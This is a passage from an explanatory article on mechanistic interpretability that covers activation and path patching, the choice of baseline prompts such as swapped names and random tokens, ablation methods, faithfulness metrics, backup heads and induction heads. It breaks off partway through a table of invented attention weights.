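# Swapped names and random tokens as tests of whether a language-model circuit ignores content

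## What it means for a circuit to ignore content

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Researchers who study language models this way often claim that a small set of components follows the pattern of a prompt, such as which word occurs twice or which name comes third, and would do the same with other words in those places. They test such a claim by changing the words and keeping the pattern. They may swap the names in a sentence, fill its positions with random tokens, or write a version that is grammatical but false.

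The results are easy to misread because a component can ignore the words in one respect and depend on them in another. For example, a component that copies names may attend to the same position in every sentence, while its output changes with the name there.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. Because layers add to the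 stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed to the final sum. At the last position, the model converts that sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its top prediction for the next token.

Two types of component write to the stream. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and most claims about ignoring content concern them. For each position i, a head assigns a weight Aᵢⱼ to position i itself and to every earlier position j, with the weights adding up to one. It then adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at those positions to the stream at i:

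output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j. The attention weights come from the head's query-key (QK) circuit, and a head "attends to" a position when the weight there is high. The matrix W_OV belongs to the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so one can hold the attention weights fixed and vary what the head moves, or the reverse.

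In the broad sense, a "circuit" is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and the paper attributes most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Its main measure is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. The difference is more useful here than the score for "Mary" alone because a component that raises all names' scores equally does not change it.

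### Patching and ablation

A head that attends to an interesting word may still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test this by replacing the head's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) and checking whether the answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, activation patching, as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda scale the effect so that 0 means the corrupted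 performance and 1 means full recovery.

Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this noising, and calls patching from clean to corrupted denoising. Noising shows which activations the model needs to keep its behaviour, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it. Path patching is a finer variant that replaces activations only along chosen paths between components.

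Ablation is a cruder method, meant to remove all of a component's information. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never receive in normal use, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes only the information that varies across the set, so if every sentence in the set repeats a name, the average will still carry the information that some name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

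Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with its value on one other prompt, which makes it the same operation as noising. For questions about content, it differs from mean ablation because a head that carried "Mary" now carries "Alice" instead of carrying no name.

### Four claims under one name

A prompt is a sequence of tokens x = t₁ t₂ … tₙ. Let σ be a map that always gives a token the same replacement and never gives two different tokens the same one. Applying σ at every position produces a new prompt, σ(x), in which two positions hold the same token if and only if they do in x. To preserve the grammar as well, σ must leave words like "when" and "to" unchanged and replace names only with names. Something is content-independent, relative to a stated set of prompts and replacements, if none of those replacements changes it on any of those prompts. Four different claims fit this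 definition.

1. Same attention: the head gives every position in σ(x) the weight that it gave the same position in x.
2. Same output: the head writes the same vector on σ(x) as on x.
3. Matching answer: if the model answers y to x, it answers σ(y) to σ(x). When Mary becomes Alice, the answer becomes "Alice".
4. Harmless patch: if the researcher runs the model on x but puts in the head's activation from σ(x), the logit difference between the original two names stays where it was.

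In practice nobody finds exact equality, so each claim comes with a tolerance, and usually with an average over many prompts.

A copying head can pass "same attention" but must fail "same output". Suppose that a head, at the last position of the Mary and John sentence, puts all its attention weight on position 2, and that its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. If Mary is replaced with Alice and John with Bob, the head can still put all its weight on position 2, which passes "same attention" perfectly. But its output must change, because it adds a vector that promotes "Mary" on the original prompt and one that promotes "Alice" on the new prompt. If the two vectors were identical, the head would be promoting "Mary" in a sentence about Alice, so it would not be copying.

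The same head will normally fail "harmless patch" too. Its activation from the Alice sentence doesn't favor Mary over John, so its contribution to the logit difference disappears. Yet the whole model can give a matching answer because the head depends on the name in this way. Such heads are common. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be significantly copying, and Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that passed a copying test on more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Calling one of these heads content-independent is only half true unless the claim specifies in what respect.

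"Same output" guarantees "harmless patch", because the patch would replace a vector with itself. The reverse does not hold, because a head's output may carry the name in a part of the vector that no later component uses for this task, or that shifts both logits equally. "Matching answer" describes the whole model, so it doesn't establish what any individual head does. A model could answer correctly for both common and rare names while using a different route for each.

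### Three ways to change a sentence

| Design | Example | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | | |
| Swapped names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | order, repetition, grammar, plausibility | the identity of the names |
| Random tokens | river purple if anchor seven glass until copper mild anchor pencil nor velvet glass | order and repetition | grammar, meaning, the presence of names |
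| Corrupted meaning | When Mary and John went to the moon, John gave a volcano to | names, repetition, grammar | plausibility |

Swapping names is the narrowest change, and it is easy to get wrong. Changing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" is not a one-for-one swap, because John becomes both Bob and Carol. It also removes the repeated name that indicates who receives the drink. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such variants of a very similar sentence, each of which traces a different property. Changing the values of the names shows where the model represents those values, making Mary the giver shows where it represents which person is the recipient, and bringing in an unrelated third name shows what depends on a name being repeated.

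Using random tokens changes the sentence much more than swapping names does. The original sentence contains two repeated tokens, "John" and "to", and the random version keeps both repeats in place ("anchor" and "glass") but removes the task. A string of unrelated words has no giver or recipient, so "purple", which stands where Mary stood, is no longer the right answer. The pattern supports at most the prediction "until", which followed "glass" the first time. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that came after it, would promote "until". Random tokens can show whether a head attends to repeats, but not whether a circuit for indirect objects works on any pair of names. They suit tasks that consist only of repetition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task, in which the model is given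 A B C D … A B C and has to produce D.

A milder kind of nonsense text keeps the grammar of real sentences, and researchers used it before circuit research began. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form and left the function words alone. They then tested whether recurrent networks still chose the verb form that agreed in number with an earlier word. Accuracy fell only moderately, from 81.0% to 74.1% in English and from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, shuffling content words among positions with the same grammatical tag.

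The form of a prompt usually agrees with what is likely in the world, and corrupting the meaning removes that agreement. For the Mary and John sentence this is a mild test, since a trip to the moon does not suggest a different recipient. The test is harder when the meaning favours a different answer from the form, as when the valid conclusion of an argument is a false statement.

All of these designs need prompts with equal numbers of tokens, because copying an activation from position 10 of one prompt into position 10 of another only works if the positions correspond. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patched only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting or inserting words changes the token count. It also discarded any example whose two versions differed in length.

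### New inputs and borrowed activations

A researcher can run the whole model on a changed prompt and check where the heads attend, what they write, or whether the answer changes to match. These checks test the claims about attention, output and answers. But every component receives the new words at once, so a change in the answer does not show where in the model it arose.

The same prompt can also supply activations for patching, in which case the model's answer to it doesn't matter. The researcher saves one component's activation, inserts it into a run on the original sentence, and leaves everything upstream of that component unchanged. This method can test only the patching claim, but it links the result to a particular component, which a new input alone cannot do.

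The meaning of a patching result depends on what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that only encode that the answer is a country, because their activations are similar on both prompts. A researcher who believes that a head ignores names therefore expects no effect when patching it from a swapped-name prompt.

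If swapping the names has no effect, the head may ignore names, or it may do nothing at all. Telling these apart requires a second patch, from a prompt that keeps the names and changes the pattern, which should reduce performance. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on the heads that detect a repeated name, and compared the resulting drops in logit difference with the drop from patching the next heads in the chain. Patching from sentences with other names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop, while altering the position information produced at least 88%. Together, these results are good evidence that on these sentences the heads pass on where the repeated name stood, and very little about which name it was.

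### What a pass and a failure permit

Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts in the experiment, and the same caution applies when the changed prompts serve as new inputs. Wang and colleagues drew their names from a list of 100 English first names and put them into 15 sentence templates, each in two orders of the names. If a head passes on those prompts, we still don't know what it does with surnames, cities or invented words. Much of the attraction of random tokens is that a researcher can draw them from the entire vocabulary, although the prompt is then no longer a sentence. A good average can also hide failures on individual inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out.

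Patching can also make a head seem to ignore names when it doesn't. If two heads both carry the name and either one is sufficient, overwriting one of them changes little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it ignores names. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate. Some models also contain backup heads that take over when another head is disrupted. In one case they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head's contribution was still visible but looked much too small. Patching the suspected heads together is the obvious remedy. The choice of measure can also mislead, because a head that raises the logits of Mary and John equally doesn't change the difference between them, however much its output depends on the words.

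A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. The simplest explanation is that the circuit depends on content after all, and the head attends to "John" because it is "John", not because it is a repeat. But the head may also have worked correctly while another part of the model failed. Early layers may not represent a rare token as a name, or later components may favour a common word over the right one. To tell these explanations apart, one can check the head's attention on the prompts that failed. If the attention weights are where they should be, the QK circuit is probably not the cause.

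The third possible cause of a head's failure is the input itself. Zhang and Nanda corrupted sentences of the Mary and John type in two ways. They either replaced the second "John" with the other name or added random noise to the vector for that token. On clean sentences, the three copying heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. After the replacement, they worked normally, with the roles of the names exchanged. Under noise, they gave one name a weight of 0.26 and the other 0.21, so they no longer distinguished clearly between them. Repairing the heads that normally steer them restored the logit difference fully after the replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism itself as well as removing information. The finding applies to random tokens only by analogy, because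 each is a real token that the model could have seen in training. Still, a string of fourteen unrelated words is unusual input for a language model, and a head that fails on it might work normally in any sentence that someone would write.

Research on nonsense sentences gives some reason to think that a model can perform worse on them without using a different mechanism. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested people and BERT, an early transformer, and found that both made more agreement errors when the sentences were meaningless. The effect was stronger for BERT, but the human errors presumably don't show that the participants didn't know how English verbs agree. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did better on grammars built on phrase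 structure than on grammars with rules about word position, and that this advantage shrank on nonsense sentences. Even so, to a significant extent, the same neurons mattered for nonsense sentences as for natural English.

If a head passes with swapped names but fails on random tokens, it may depend on names or on a grammatical sentence, or the random string may be too unusual for the earlier layers that supply its input. Prompts that put invented names in the ordinary sentence, or ordinary names among nonsense verbs and nouns, can narrow down the explanation.

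## Path patching and the choice of baseline prompt

When a researcher replaces a head's output, every later component that reads from the residual stream receives the change. The model's answer may then shift because the head affects the logits directly or because it affects another head that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to separate these possibilities. The method replaces activations from an original prompt with activations from a baseline prompt, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a head appears essential or appears to do nothing.

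### The algorithm

Path patching measures how the attention head being tested, called the sender, influences one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or the query, key or value input to a later head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the query vector from the position where it writes with the key vector from each position it might read. The value vectors carry the information it moves.

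To test one sender, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. Run the baseline prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the baseline prompt and hold every other head at its stored output from the original. Let the MLPs and layer norms (rescaling steps) recompute as usual. Record the value that the receiver would take.
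4. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything else recompute, and measure how far the logit difference has moved.

In step 3, the sender's new output can reach the receiver along the residual stream or through MLPs, but not through another attention head, because the outputs of all the other heads are fixed. If the receiver is the query of a copying head, step 4 shows how much the answer depends on what the sender writes into that query. The copying head recomputes its attention from the altered query, and only this changes the logits.

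Wang and colleagues searched backwards through the model, starting with the final residual stream as the receiver. They patched every head in turn and averaged the effects over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then used the queries of those heads as receivers, and did a further round of patching based on the heads that influenced these queries.

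### Direct and total effect

A head's total effect is the drop in logit difference when the researcher replaces its output everywhere and lets all later components respond. This is what ordinary activation patching measures. Its direct effect is the drop when the replacement can reach the logits only along routes that avoid other attention heads:

total effect = LD(original) − LD(sender replaced, later components recomputed)

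direct effect = LD(original) − LD(sender replaced, other heads frozen)

By convention, a path counts as "direct" here even if it passes through several MLPs. Freezing the MLPs as well would give different numbers.

A head that detects a repeated name can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because it works by changing what other heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that two different arrangements can also have the same total effect. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A writes to the output itself, and B reads from A and strengthens or partly cancels its signal. Patching A as a whole doesn't distinguish them, but path patching does, because it finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second.

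Direct effects measured one path at a time may not add up to the total effect, because attention weights and layer norms respond non-linearly and heads interact. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they studied the heads that steer the copying heads. Later copying heads depended on earlier ones, and path patching does not capture that interaction. For that experiment, Wang and colleagues went back to replacing whole outputs and recomputing the rest of the model.

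### Only differences between the prompts leave a trace

If one ignores the later MLPs and holds the scale of the final layer norm fixed, the direct effect of a head at the last position has a simple form:

direct effect ≈ [o(original) − o(baseline)] · (u_Mary − u_John)

Here o is the head's output on each prompt, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors the model uses to turn the residual stream into the logits for the two names. A head that raised the "Mary" logit relative to the "John" logit by the same amount on every prompt would therefore have no measurable effect under any baseline.

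A patch inserts information as well as removing it. Suppose a copying head adds 2 to the difference between Mary's score and John's. If the baseline prompt is about Alice, the patched head promotes "Alice" instead, so its contribution to the difference falls to 0 and the measured effect is 2. If the baseline replaces Mary with John, the patched head promotes "John", so its contribution becomes -2 and the measured effect is 4. The head is equally important in both cases, so researchers can't compare raw effect sizes across baselines.

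Recent studies have built this into their designs. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one kind of counterfactual prompt that changes the symbol for the correct answer and another that changes the answer content, on the grounds that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for reward models, which score responses according to human preferences. The preference data already contain the two prompts, one ending in the preferred response and the other in the rejected one. However, the two responses can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and a patch between them traces every difference that the model represents.

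A broad baseline can also hide which component depends on which word. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into the answer. With random English words as the baseline, overwriting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. This shows which parts are involved, but not which word each one depends on. Two narrower baselines, one replacing only "Nobel" and one replacing only "Peace", would show that.

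### What each baseline removes and keeps

The original sentence for all the rows below is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Baseline | Example | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names exchanged throughout | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | which name repeats and which is the answer | the repeat and its positions, the two names, grammar |
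| Only the last name exchanged | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | which name repeats, where it first stood, the answer | the fact that a name repeats, grammar |
| Three unrelated names ("ABC") | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | the original names, the repeat, a single plausible recipient | names in the usual places, grammar |
| Random tokens without repeats | river purple if anchor seven glass until copper mild candle pencil nor velvet stone | names, repeats, grammar, meaning | length and position |
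| Gaussian noise on an embedding | the original, with random numbers added to the vector for the second "John" | the identity of that token, if the noise is strong enough | the other tokens |
| Dataset average | the mean activation over a set of prompts | whatever varies across the set | whatever is constant across the set |

Exchanging the names throughout the prompt changes only its content. Exchanging only the final name also changes the structure, because the repeated name now first appears in position 2 instead of position 4. A head that passes on this position should show no effect with the first baseline and a large effect with the second.

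Wang and colleagues used the ABC baseline in their search for the circuit. For path patching, they took activations from a single ABC sentence. For mean ablation, they averaged activations within each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Both methods preserve the information that certain positions hold names, so patching could not reveal whether a head works only when it reads a name. One could test for this dependence by keeping the grammar and the repetition but replacing the names with other nouns, as in "When tables and chairs went to the store, chairs gave a drink to".

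A baseline prompt of random tokens removes the names, but it can also make heads that handle only grammar look like part of the circuit. Suppose a head only detects that a noun phrase should follow "gave a drink to". It does not help choose between Mary and John, but replacing its output with its output on a random string may disrupt every later component that relies on the sentence being grammatical, which would lower the logit difference.

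### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a copying head at the last position is the only component that writes to the logits, and it adds 10 × (attention on Mary − attention on John) to the logit difference. Two earlier heads write to its query. A grammar head signals that a person's name should come next, which raises the copying head's total attention on names from 0.1 to 0.8. A repeat head signals where the repeated name stood. With that signal, Mary gets three quarters of the attention on names, and without it the names share that attention equally.

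On the original sentence, Mary gets 0.6 and John 0.2, so the logit difference is 4.0. If the grammar signal disappears, the weights are 0.075 and 0.025, and the difference is 0.5. If the repeat signal disappears, both names get 0.4 and the difference is zero. The results of patching each head's path to the query are as follows, assuming that the repeat head also works on random tokens:

| Baseline (all numbers invented) | After patching the grammar head | After patching the repeat head |
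|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Names swapped one for one (Alice, Bob, Bob) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| ABC (Alice, Bob, Carol) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Random tokens, repeats kept | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Random tokens, no repeats | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Replacing the grammar head's output appears to have little effect under ABC, but under random tokens it removes 88% of the logit difference. Both measurements are correct, because the model needs the head to complete the sentence, but the head carries no information about which of the two names is right. A researcher who used only random tokens might wrongly list the head as part of the mechanism that chooses between the names.

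The row with swapped names is no better on its own, because neither head shows any effect there. Only the ABC row distinguishes a head that tracks repetition regardless of the name from one that has nothing to do with repetition. The direct effect on the logits would not distinguish them, because it is zero for both heads under every baseline. In this example, they act only through the copying head's query.

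### Noise against token replacement

By 2023, noise and token replacement were both common ways to corrupt a prompt, and Zhang and Nanda also compared them on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. The peak was no longer prominent with token replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the largest effect under noise was two to five times the largest under replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result.

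They then used their two corruptions of the second "John" to search for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time across 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Whichever measure they used, the two corruptions revealed different sets of heads. With probability as the measure, for example, replacement revealed three of the four heads that steer the copying heads, and noise revealed two. Noise also made one early head appear to harm performance, although that head normally helps by attending to the first mention of the name. The head largely stopped attending to that mention under noise, which is consistent with the disruption of the copying heads in the same study.

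The results also depended on which token was corrupted. The experiment that corrupted the second mention missed most of the copying heads, but when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of each name, almost every technique found all three. They also tested the three-unrelated-names baseline with two measures, probability and logit difference. This baseline lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005, so no head could lower it noticeably further. Probability therefore missed the two heads that work against the right answer, but the logit difference detected them.

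Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary example of the task. They suggest noise only when no similar token exists or the prompts would differ in length. Their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, only restored clean activations in corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, putting corrupted activations into clean prompts, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about their method.

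### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

A baseline matters again when researchers test a finished circuit. They ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour:

faithfulness = 100 × LD(circuit alone) / LD(full model)

Wang and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score using other reasonable ablation methods. The scores were substantially higher when they ablated single connections between components instead of whole components. The scores fell when they took replacements from individual ABC sentences instead of an average, and fell further when they ablated at every token position. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with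 specified connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even details that seem minor changed the measured faithfulness. It rose with the number of ABC sentences in the average and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. Individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average close to 100% can come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

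Miller and colleagues argue that for several of these choices there is no correct method. They support this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the preceding characters are "x". One connection in the model carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so under resampling the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit.

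An earlier evaluation tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, against the connections needed under zero ablation, and none fully recovered them. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the connections needed under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They write, "The ablation partly determines the task." For the Mary and John sentence, they suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for one who takes it as given that the model will output a name. The grammar head in the invented example would belong to the circuit only in the first case.

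Later work has accepted the point but has not settled on a standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues still list the choice between zero, mean and resampling ablation among the factors that may change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task.

### Why one study allows only similar words

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) uses a modified form of path patching on a task where the particular words are essential, the processing of idioms such as "a piece of cake" by Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google. The baseline for "That was a piece of cake" is a sentence like "That was a slice of cake". The replacement word must remove the figurative meaning but keep the grammar intact and change the literal meaning as little as possible. Its embedding must also be close to the original's. In "kicked the bucket", "booted" is an acceptable replacement for "kicked", but "kicks" is not, because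 "kicks the bucket" is still about dying.

The measure is also different, since an idiom's meaning may not show up in the next token. Gomes compares the model's internal vector at the last token with the vector for a plain paraphrase, "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) was about 0.6 for the idiom and below about 0.45 for the altered versions. The search then replaces as many connections as possible with their values from the altered sentence. It keeps only the connections whose replacement changes this similarity by more than a threshold, usually between 0.004 and 0.008.

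Gomes restricts the replacements because patching almost any connection would cross that threshold if the new word were different enough. An unrelated non-English word, for instance, would bring far too many components into the circuit. Random tokens cause the same problem, because the patch would pick up everything that separates an English phrase from a broken one. But a very similar word can miss components, because it may not differ from the original in the feature a given head responds to. Gomes therefore runs the search separately for several replacements ("chunk" and "slice" for "piece", "cupcake" and "pie" for "cake") and takes the union of the circuits.

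The resulting circuit covers what distinguishes an idiom from a closely related literal phrase. It leaves out heads that treat "piece" and "slice" the same way, however much they contribute to reading the phrase. Those heads would be the relevant ones for a claim about content-independence. Finding them would require this baseline to show that patching them has no effect, and a different baseline to show that they matter.

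### Are patched activations natural?

Patching puts the model into a state that it might never reach by itself. If the model responds to that state differently from how it normally computes, the experiment could give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection with a geometric argument that combining coordinates from two natural vectors can produce a vector outside the natural range. The paper also measures such shifts in real models for three techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the part of a vector that encodes a chosen variable.

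A shift is harmless if the patched vector differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. It can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a positive score means class A. When they add the average difference between A and B to an input of class B, the score rises to 0.5, the same as for one of the natural A inputs. The patch looks successful from the output alone, but the whole score comes from a unit that no natural input of either class activates.

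Path patching from a real prompt has an advantage over noise, zeros and averages, because the model produced the sender's replacement output on some input. The combination is still artificial, because one head has its output from a sentence about Alice while the others have theirs from a sentence about Mary, and the receiver gets a version of the residual stream that the rest of the model does not receive. Grant and colleagues did not test the patching of heads or paths, so their measurements don't show how often this causes problems.

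Liu and Chen (2026) offer a partial reply in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason. They then developed a test to detect such cases. The test repeats the patched run while keeping each later MLP neuron's activation within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If most of the effect disappears, the patch depended on abnormal activity. By this test, none of the successful patches that replaced a full activation in the unmodified models depended on abnormal activity. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and, in three of the models, indirect objects.

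This is reassuring, but Liu and Chen patched the whole residual stream at one position, not single heads or paths. They also found that their test caught 80 to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. One would expect patching a single head to produce such combinations.

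Liu and Chen found that distrusting patched activations that lie far from natural ones did worse than chance on the pronoun task, for two common distance measures. Successes by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. The clearest problems arose when a search was free to optimise the intervention. When pathways of the more easily detected kinds were present on that task, 81 to 100% of the successes from distributed alignment search went through them. Path patching doesn't optimise the vector it inserts, which leaves less opportunity to find such a shortcut, but a researcher who tries many baselines and reports the best one is also running a search.

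### Backup heads

The other standing objection is that the model may compensate for a patch. Wang and colleagues ablated all three of their copying heads at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and one head that normally works against the right answer now supported it. The paper names eight backup heads and suggests that training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network, may have made the model robust to such losses, but it does not test that explanation.

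Path patching partly prevents such compensation. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the other heads have fixed outputs, so they can't compensate for the sender. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that replacing a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6. The gap of 1.4 suggests that later heads made up for most of the loss. If the receiver is the query of an earlier head, the model recomputes everything after it in step 4, and later heads can compensate again.

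The direction of patching also affects which heads a researcher finds. When either of two heads is enough for the right answer, noising may miss both, but denoising finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising is the better choice when the model needs both heads, because it finds both. Researchers rarely know the arrangement in advance, so it makes sense to try both directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states.

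To check whether a whole circuit has missed its backups, Wang and colleagues introduced a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K any subset of the circuit's heads. For every K, this gap should be small:

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If the circuit left out the backup heads, removing the copying heads would ruin the circuit but not the model, and the gap would be large. There are too many subsets to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that chose heads one by one to maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So even with the backup heads included in the circuit, removing some combinations of heads affected the circuit and the model very differently. A test with swapped names on the known heads can't establish how the missing parts of the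 mechanism treat names.

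## Induction heads tested on repeated random tokens

Induction heads are the best-known components that researchers think follow a pattern regardless of the words in it. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLPs. When a text contains A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and promotes it as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) states that this rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", but adds that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token.

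### How two heads complete a pattern

In the text "anchor glass river anchor", an induction head at the second "anchor" should attend to "glass". A head in the first layer can't do this, because the embedding of "glass" contains no record of the token before it. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head attends from every position to the position before it, and writes the identity of that token into the residual stream. At "glass", the stream now also carries the information that "anchor" came before.
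2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token, "anchor". The query matches the key at "glass", because that key includes what the previous-token head wrote there.
3. The OV circuit of the induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "glass".

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output enters the keys of another. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the sequence and contributes little.

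In this idealised form, the head passes "same attention" and fails "same output", like the copying head in the Mary and John sentence. The identity of the attended token does not affect the attention weight, but it fully determines what the head writes.

### Why researchers use random tokens

A model can often predict a repeated word in ordinary text without using the repetition. After "Harry", for example, it may predict "Potter" because the two words often occur together. A head may also attend to an earlier "Potter" because that word is a plausible continuation, not because it followed "Harry" in this text. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to rule out such heads.

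When a researcher repeats a sequence of random tokens, a model can't use statistics about which words go together to predict them. It has no way to predict the first copy and can predict the second only from the repetition. Elhage and colleagues showed their model a random sequence three times, and its induction heads attended where the theory predicted. They considered this probably the hardest test for such heads.

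Olsson and colleagues then used the test to define induction heads, because the mechanism is much harder to find in the weights of a large model with MLPs than in those of a small attention-only model. By their definition, an induction head must show two properties on repeated random tokens. One is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The other is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

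### The prefix-matching and copying scores

For a sequence of N random tokens shown twice, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the prefix-matching score as

PM = (1/N) · Σ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, summed over i from N+1 to 2N (with n = N)

This is the head's average attention weight, over the second copy, on the token that came next the first time. Take the six-token sequence "river glass anchor river glass anchor", so that N is 3, and suppose that a head has these invented weights:

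| Current token | Earlier occurrence | Token it should attend to | Attention weight there |
|---|---|---|---|
| river (position 4) | position 1 | glass (position 2) | 0.9 |
| glass (position 5) | position 2 | anchor (position 3) | 0.8 |
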